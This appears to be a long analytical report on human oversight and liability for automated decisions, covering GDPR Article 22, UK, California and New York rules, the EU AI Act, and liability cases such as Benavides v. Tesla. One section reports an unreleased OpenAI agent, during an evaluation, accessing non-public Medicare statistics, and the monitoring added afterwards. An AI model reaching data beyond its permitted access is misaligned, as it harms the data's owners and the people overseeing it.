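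Some practical questions would have exposed this on the day of her appointment:

- Can she switch the system off today without asking anyone, and has she tried it? Ghanem wants organisations to run halt drills and log how long they take.
- Can she pay for what happens next? If the office has no staff to process cases by hand, claimants will miss their payments and she will come under pressure to switch the software back on.
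- Who tells her about errors? If she hears only from the team that runs the software, she depends on people with a reason to play problems down.
- What does stopping the system cost her? An owner whose bonus depends on the savings has a reason to wait for another month's figures.

An owner who lacks the power to halt the system or add caseworkers can at least request these actions in writing. If the operations director refuses, the office should record the refusal under his name, and he should answer for the errors that follow. That would also discourage casual refusals.

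Robodebt suggests that giving an owner the power to stop a system is not enough. Campbell headed the department, with far more money and authority than any AI lead, and the scheme continued. An owner also needs a reason to expect that someone outside will ask why they didn't use that power.

### OpenAI before an Australian committee

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model acting as an agent during an evaluation got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

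Kwon said the delay happened because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even if it had only partial information. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. He said this had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

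Accountability was at the right level in one respect, because a senior executive took questions about what an agent had done and called it the company's failure, without blaming the agent or a junior engineer. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to appear, and the committee had to rely heavily on the company's account, much as the Ombudsman had relied on officials in 2017. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make such reports mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

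## What the law counts as human involvement

Having a caseworker approve each cut may change which laws apply to the benefits office. Some of the main rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that a computer makes alone. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" in the EU's rule as a long-standing concern. The obvious worry is that an organisation can avoid the rule by adding a person who changes nothing.

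Suppose the rules for solely automated decisions would cost the office 100,000 euros a year in explanations, appeals and legal advice. At 30 euros an hour, approving 10,000 cuts in ten seconds each would cost about 830 euros, and reviewing each for five minutes would cost about 25,000. If a regulator accepts any approval as human involvement, the office has every reason to choose the ten-second approvals. If only a proper review counts, the office still saves money by staying outside the rules, but the claimants get a proper review.

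A nominal reviewer can leave benefit claimants worse off than no reviewer. When a decision is solely automated, EU law generally entitles the affected person to have a human review it, to give her side and to contest the result. If a caseworker clicks to approve a benefit cut and the decision therefore no longer counts as solely automated, the claimant loses that right to a real review, although she may still have an ordinary benefits appeal.

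### The score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

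The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA judgment. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

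That argument would have left OQ with no way to get the score explained, because SCHUFA could point to the lender as the decision-maker, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score's effect depended on how banks used it, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

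A bank employee may still sign the refusal, but SCHUFA has already made the decision that matters under Article 22, so her signature doesn't add human involvement to that decision. The judges chose this reading partly because companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on the German court's factual finding about low scores, so the result might differ for a lender that uses scores differently. A lender's reliance on scores is easy to measure wrongly. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with low scores, and refuses 98 of those 100. It also refuses 300 of the other 900 for reasons such as unstable income. Its decisions match the scores only about 70 percent of the time, which looks independent, yet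 it refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores.

The phrase "draws strongly" also measures how much the score influences the decision, rather than how carefully the employee reviews it. An employee who checks every file and agrees with an accurate score looks as dependent on it as one who never opens a file, and an employee who overrides a fifth of the low scores at random looks more independent than either.

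The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment is harder to apply to an office that runs its own software. Poland's job centre clerks rejected fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles their software assigned, so the profile determined the outcome about as firmly as a low SCHUFA score did. But the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it, and a job centre can't send the unemployed person to someone else for an explanation. A court could still extend the reasoning, since the person is no better protected when one organisation does both jobs.

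In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest fine for breaking Article 22, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the Dutch authority's finding of a breach to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, but a current policy wouldn't show what happened in 2018.

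The authority therefore didn't have to decide how much review is enough. Its 2025 draft guidance doesn't count rubber-stamping as meaningful human intervention, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). If an Uber employee had clicked through each deactivation, the authority would have needed evidence of what that employee read and could change, which is much harder to get than evidence that no employee was involved.

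### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives fuller criteria in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

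California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in binding regulations. The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three requirements a reviewer must meet for her involvement to count.

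| | UK: "meaningful human involvement" | California: "human involvement" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The ICO's draft expects training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision |
| Authority | The ICO's draft expects discretion and authority to alter the decision before it applies to the person | She must have authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis |
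| Analysis | The Act requires attention to profiling; the ICO's draft expects a review of the relevant data for every decision | She must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information |
| Applies from | 5 February 2026, and not to earlier decisions | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology |
| Who must prove it | The Act's test doesn't say, but organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance with data protection principles, and the ICO's draft tells them to record the human's part | The definition doesn't say, so a business relying on it would be wise to keep evidence of all three elements |

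Both tests depend on what the reviewer did, whereas the CJEU looked at how strongly the score determined the outcome. A careful reviewer can therefore pass them even if they nearly always agree with good software. If someone checks the reviewer's work, overriding the software at random isn't enough to pass.

California's wording is stricter about what information a reviewer must consider. If a reviewer at a Californian company, like the benefits caseworker, never saw a payslip, they would have analysed the output without the "other information" that could change the decision. The company might reply that nothing else was relevant, but that is hard to maintain once somebody has complained about back pay. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a Californian benefits office.

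The National Law Review describes human involvement as an exception that lets an organisation avoid the regulations' burdens. An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making. That draft would probably have covered a lender whose employees relied heavily on a credit score, even if they read every file. Under the final text, the same lender has no duties under these provisions if its employees' review is real. This is a defensible compromise, but it assumes that a conscientious reviewer removes the danger, and biased advice still swayed the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

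Organisations in Britain now have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because the law restricts automated decisions less. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them, let them make representations and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Outside those limits, an office can openly automate a decision and offer real review to anyone who objects. That may serve claimants better than a nominal check of every file, although people who don't know their payment is wrong won't ask for a review.

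The ICO's draft is strict about what counts as human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any particular decision. Spot checks don't count either, because some decisions never receive one. The fraud analyst who can stop payments but hasn't opened a given one presumably wouldn't count as involved in that payment. Of the three roles, only authorization takes a decision outside the rules, however well people perform monitoring and governance.

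The ICO's test can discourage selective review even when it reduces errors. In the earlier example, the benefits office made fewer errors when caseworkers reviewed only the 1,000 uncertain cuts instead of all 10,000. Under the test, the other 9,000 are solely automated decisions, and each requires safeguards. An office that wanted to avoid those safeguards would go back to reviewing every cut, and its mistakes would harm more claimants and taxpayers.

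The draft's example of meaningful involvement is weak. An HR manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee for lateness, but the draft doesn't specify whether the manager considered anything else, such as an agreed late start. Reviewing only the system's own data would be close to what the benefits caseworker does. The draft also addresses workplace pressure less directly than the ICO did earlier. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) records the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. The five criteria in the 2026 draft mention discretion and authority but not penalties, though the ICO says the list isn't exhaustive. A regulator should still be able to argue that a coordinator has little discretion if her manager disciplines her for departing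 from a prediction.

An organisation may also avoid the rules on automated decisions without using a human reviewer. Under the ICO's draft, software that merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept, may not be making a decision of its own. The draft treats an automatic benefits assessment based on profiling as a decision, but a department running something like Robodebt could argue that averaging was just a formula its officials had chosen. The better answer is that applying the formula still evaluated each person's income, and did so incorrectly.

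The guidance isn't settled. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 and planned a final version for the summer, while a statutory code isn't due before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers can also change the test by declaring, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore accept a quick signature for parking penalties, for example.

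The Act already has a similar rule for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer's power to veto decisions would be enough to keep them out of this category, even if she never used it.

Employers seem to have found even the ordinary test difficult. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. It published the findings on the same day as the draft guidance. These employers aren't a representative sample, and the finding doesn't show how many of them believed their recruiters' involvement was enough.

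### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies a broader test to hiring software. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use such a tool must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool.

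The city's rules narrowed the word "assist", which otherwise seems broad enough to cover a tool whose human reviewer is only nominal. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgement. The law doesn't apply if an employer gives the score 30 percent of the weight and the CV and interview 35 percent each, but it does if the score gets 36 percent and the other two get 32 each. Few employers calculate their decisions so precisely, and applicants can't see the weights. An employer can in effect decide that it needs no audit by saying that its recruiters consider the whole person.

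In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits for 18, or fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates for 13. They don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An outsider can't tell whether an employer ignored the law, used no such software, or reasonably judged that its software fell outside the definition.

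The city's enforcement agency also had trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a New York State Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one. Thirty-two companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city, but the two public bodies reached very different results from the same evidence.

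Requiring disclosure would help more than adding another qualifier to the definition. If every employer that used scoring software had to register it and explain why it thought the law did or didn't apply, the city could at least check the reasons. Under the present rules, an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt leaves no record of that decision for anyone to question.

### Duties that don't depend on the reviewer

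The EU AI Act starts from a system's purpose and lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission takes the position that human involvement doesn't change this classification. Even final Commission guidelines don't bind the courts, but the position fits the structure of the Act, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

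A provider can still avoid the high-risk duties under Article 6, which exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A provider that wants the exemption may therefore describe its software as preparation for a human's judgement, much as SCHUFA did. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so software that scores job applicants would remain high-risk. The benefits software might not qualify as AI under the Act, because it makes a fixed comparison of two income figures and the Act excludes software that only executes rules people wrote.

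For systems that are high-risk, Article 14 gives the provider the job of making oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case
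- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

If the Act applies to the benefits office, the provider would have to build a screen that lets the caseworker refuse a cut and understand what the income figure represents. The office would have to train her and let her refuse. Neither article addresses whether ten seconds per file is enough. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to use her authority, and that seems right, but the office's lawyers would point out that legislators could have written the word "time".

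Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, need a person's approval case by case. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Checking separately matters more than the number of people who sign off. Two reviewers who each independently catch 40 percent of false matches together catch 64 percent, but they may catch barely more than 40 percent if the second assumes that the first has already checked.

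The duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance is unusual because legislators put a concept from psychology into a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find two main weaknesses in it. First, the duty falls on the provider, although automation bias also depends on the setting where people work. A provider can put a warning on the caseworker's screen but can't give her more time. Second, awareness is difficult to enforce. A court would struggle to establish whether a reviewer was aware of the bias when she made the decision, or whether awareness would have changed it.

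They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. They also propose that the technical standards that put the Act into practice refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result. Experimental evidence supports their concern that awareness may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants followed the biased AI as much as the fair one, even when warned about it. The warning was more about the AI's bias than about participants' tendency to defer to it, but a general reminder about over-reliance would probably work no better. Relying on standards also has a weakness, because companies that benefit from cheap compliance help write them.

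None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, EU legislators postponed them on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger simplification package, and are still negotiating the package's GDPR amendments. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and will now apply to them from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an EU employer's recruiters have to satisfy the GDPR but not the AI Act's staffing duties.

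### Ten seconds per applicant

Suppose an international company runs its own software to score job applicants and recommend whom to reject. A recruiter spends ten seconds on each recommendation. She sees the score and a one-line summary, may reinstate anyone, and confirms 99 percent of the rejections without opening a CV. The table assumes that a regulator knows all this.

| Rule | Does her signature take the rejection outside the rule? |
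|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because the score settles almost every rejection, though the company could argue that SCHUFA concerned a separate scoring agency |
| UK Act with the ICO's draft guidance | No, because she doesn't consider the relevant data |
| California's regulations | No, because she analyses nothing beyond the output |
| New York's Local Law 144 | No, because the company relies on the score alone |
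| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, because they apply with or without her |

A company can pass off a signature as human review much more easily when the regulator knows less. If the company's log records only the reviewer's name and the word "confirmed", it can claim that she read the CVs, and in New York it does not have to tell the city that it has the software. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to contradict the claim. A log of which documents she opened, and for how long, would quickly reveal a ten-second review. In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to record how a human was involved, but a company could take that to mean that recording her name is enough.

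Under the AI Act, the same facts would no longer help the company avoid the duties, but they could still show that it had breached them. The recruiter formally has authority. If nobody trained her to interpret the score, the company has a clear problem under Article 26. If it trained her well but gave her 360 applicants an hour to review, the case depends on whether the support required by Article 26 includes enough time.

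## Who is liable when a reviewed decision causes harm

The Dutch authority's fine of 825 million euros goes to the state, so the drivers whose accounts Uber closed receive none of it. Anyone seeking compensation for a harmful decision usually has to sue, and the defendants often blame one another.

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital one night after a fall. Software reads his brain scan and reports no bleeding. A radiologist, who works from home for an agency that covers the hospital's night shifts, looks at the scan for 40 seconds and approves the report. Both miss a small bleed. By morning the man has permanent brain damage. A court later sets damages at 2 million euros.

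The radiologist is the reviewer, the agency is her employer, the hospital is the deployer, and the software company is the provider. The man can sue all four. The rules differ between countries, but most legal systems have some version of each claim he might bring.

### From the reviewer to the provider

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in the same position would have been, and so caused the harm. The radiologist's approval makes the duty easy to establish because it shows that she took on the case, but it doesn't show that she was careless. The man needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. If most would have missed it, she probably isn't liable, despite her approval. A heavy workload is a weaker excuse, because courts tend to ask what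 a competent radiologist would have done, and they may expect a radiologist who doesn't have enough time to say so.

The agency will probably have to pay for her mistake even if it did nothing wrong itself, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work. This rule, called vicarious liability, lets the man sue a defendant with money or insurance. A reviewer can therefore add to an organisation's liability, since there would have been no careless employee if the software had issued the report alone.

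The hospital may also have been negligent, for example if it bought the software without testing it on its own scans. It can argue that having a qualified doctor review the software's output was a sensible precaution. But if the hospital knew that night staff approved reports in 40 seconds, it could foresee that they would miss bleeds. Someone else's lapse doesn't usually break the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the harm if the defendant should have foreseen that lapse.

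The man can sue the software company under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof that the company was careless. The company will reply that it sold an aid for radiologists and that the radiologist's approval was the real cause of the harm. In the United States it may have a further defence, because a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If the company had told radiologists that its software misses small bleeds, her involvement might defeat a claim for failure to warn, but it wouldn't excuse a defective design.

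The companies may also have agreed among themselves who bears the loss, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses. Suppose the software contract requires a doctor to approve every report and the hospital to indemnify the provider for any claim over an approved report. The court assigns 30 percent of the fault to the radiologist, 20 percent to the hospital and 50 percent to the provider.

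| | Owes the patient | Bears in the end, with the indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, for the radiologist | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Hospital | €400,000 | €1,400,000 |
| Provider | €1,000,000 | €0 |

The patient gets the same 2 million either way, but the radiologist's click saves the provider a million. An indemnity like this is a written liability shield that the patient will probably never see. It protects the provider only if the hospital can pay, and courts in some places refuse to enforce a promise to cover the other side's own negligence.

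If the provider goes bankrupt, the patient may lose money too. Some legal systems let him collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault. In others, each defendant owes only its own share, so he would lose a million euros.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known test of whether a supervising human removes a manufacturer's liability arose from a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in his Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph and then pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62, according to CleanTechnica (2025). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon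 died, and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

McGee settled with the victims' side separately, which left Tesla as the only defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot's design: it let drivers use it on roads it wasn't built for, checked their attention through their hands on the wheel rather than with a camera, and didn't brake for the parked Chevrolet. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Judge Beth Bloom thought the warnings in the owner's manual appeared unambiguous, but Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that she let the claim about inadequate warnings go ahead, partly on the theory that drivers could not easily access them.

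Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. In the 75 seconds before impact, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones. He admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash. The computer in McGee's car had detected the Chevrolet, but only in a mode that collected data for future features and couldn't brake.

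The sole-cause argument is partly circular. If the defect was that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, then it caused harm through McGee's inattention, so his inattention can't show that the defect played no part. Tesla's argument about evidence is better, because it is hard to show that a camera would have made McGee look up. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which made him more of a driver and less of a monitor than the name "Autopilot" suggests.

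On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the parents' loss at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune.

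Florida law makes each party pay only for its own percentage of fault, so the driver's share reduced what Tesla owed by $86.43 million. Tesla was still liable for punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the trial dwelt on Tesla's history of overstating what Autopilot could do and on suggestions that the company had deleted crash data. Tesla replied that the judge had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that such material had inflamed the jury.

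In August 2025 Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or at least cut the damages. The table shows the damages, in millions of dollars, that would remain after each cut Tesla requested.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict as it stands | 42.57 | 200 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
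| Punitive damages no higher than Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| No punitive damages, and the victims' total losses revalued at 69 | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |

A Florida statute sets the three-to-one cap, and its effect depends on which figure the court multiplies. Tripling Tesla's share of the victims' losses would limit the award to $127.71 million, but tripling their full losses would raise the cap to $387 million, which would not reduce the award.

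Bloom refused all of these requests in February 2026 and held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in a brief that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

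Marquette University Law School adds that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Most American states bar claims by people who bear most of the blame for their own injuries, so a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have recovered nothing there. The plaintiffs here were bystanders, and patients, job applicants and benefit claimants usually are too, because somebody else reviews the decision. The reviewer's carelessness therefore wouldn't bar their claims under this rule.

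Unlike most reviewers, McGee didn't work for the company whose machine he was supervising. If Tesla had employed him as a test driver, as Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, it would probably have been liable for his 67 percent share as well, and would have owed $129 million in compensation. An employer therefore gains little in a compensation claim by blaming its own reviewer.

### Blaming the software or its users

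Some companies have tried to blame the software. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ruled that the airline was as responsible for what its chatbot said as for the rest of its website.

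California made the rule explicit in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the brain scan case arose there, neither the hospital nor the software company could defend itself by arguing that the software had acted on its own.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the machine, but it leaves their other defences in place. A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and it can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The software company could therefore blame the radiologist. In California each defendant owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so the company would save money with every percentage point of fault it shifted to her. Shifting fault to a reviewer is fair when the reviewer was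 careless, but the ability to do so gives companies another reason to have a human reviewer.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results, according to Schneier. Google had argued that users can check the answers for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly, which would in effect make every reader a reviewer of the summary. The court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

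That defence is weak because people use summaries to avoid reading the sources. It is even weaker when the summary is about someone other than the reader. Schneier gives the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's AI falsely identified as a sex offender, and whose lawsuit in Ontario is ongoing. MacIsaac can't make readers check the claim, and if 10,000 people read such a summary and 95 percent check it, 500 still believe it.

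Schneier accepts that the ruling may not hold, but warns that it could be devastating for Google if it does. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and five trillion searches a year. This figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a tenth of it would be 1,600 a second.

The ruling also doesn't settle cases involving professional reviewers. A provider has much better reason to rely on the radiologist than Google has to rely on an ordinary user, because she was trained, paid and contractually required to check the software's output, while the user never agreed to check Google's.

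### The directive Europe adopted and the one it dropped

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985. Member states have to apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

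A reviewer's mistake gives the manufacturer little protection under this directive. If a defect and someone else's act both contribute to the damage, the manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation and has to recover the other party's share itself. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the claim. If these rules had governed the Benavides case and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the plaintiffs the entire $129 million in compensation, three times what it owed for its share in Florida. However, the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European courts would probably have valued the losses much lower.

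The radiologist could still affect whether the software counts as defective. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The provider can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect readings from software meant for use by a doctor. The man can reply that a hospital will foreseeably use such software at night, with a doctor who has 40 seconds. According to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning won't necessarily protect the provider from liability.

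Proving the defect may be difficult. Piernot and Ana Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. If the provider has since updated the scan software, the hospital may be unable to tell which version missed the bleed. The directive helps because it lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply.

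These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The benefits claimant who lost 280 euros a month can't use them, and neither can a rejected job applicant. They have to seek compensation under national law, which usually requires proof of fault, or under the GDPR if the organisation breached it.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output, which a claimant would otherwise have had to prove.

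The proposal's recitals excluded decisions in which the AI only gave information or advice and a human made the assessment and acted on it. The Commission reasoned that the damage could be traced to a human act, so proving the cause would be no harder than without AI. Critics objected that this left out systems with a human decision-maker, which include much of the software that affects people's lives.

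The critics had the better argument. The Commission's reasoning works if the man sues the radiologist, whose mistake he can prove from the scan, but not if he sues the hospital for choosing bad software. He then needs evidence about how the software performs, whether or not a doctor approved its report. The exclusion would also have rewarded nominal approvals, because adding one could have taken away a claimant's help with evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so neither the exclusion nor the help with evidence became law.

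### Liability by type of arrangement

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish between kinds of human involvement, both when it requires oversight and when it assigns responsibility. They don't propose percentages, but the brain scan shows how their three arrangements might work:

- If the radiologist can only release the report or hold it back, the hospital and the provider should bear nearly all the loss, unless she was seriously careless or malicious.
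- If she sees the software's result and then writes the final finding herself, she can fairly answer for that finding, and the provider for what it showed her.
- If the software asks her about several parts of the scan and revises its result after each answer, the court may be unable to say whose contribution caused the mistake.

For the last arrangement, they look to English cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. If a man had worked ten years for one employer and five for another under similar conditions, the first would pay two thirds of the damages and the second one third.

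The comparison is useful but has two weaknesses. A court can divide liability by years of exposure, but there is no obvious equivalent for a person and a piece of software. Dividing it by the number of questions put to the radiologist would reward a provider for asking many trivial ones. Proportional shares also leave claimants undercompensated when a defendant has gone out of business. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within three months, so that a victim could again claim full damages from any responsible employer. Patients harmed by the software of a small company that has since failed would want the same protection.

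The type of review arrangement is only a rough guide to how much control the reviewer had. Under the same type of arrangement, a radiologist with ten minutes to make one decision has more control than one who has to answer twelve questions in 40 seconds. A court could reasonably start from the type of arrangement, as long as either side was allowed to show that the reviewer had more or less control than usual.

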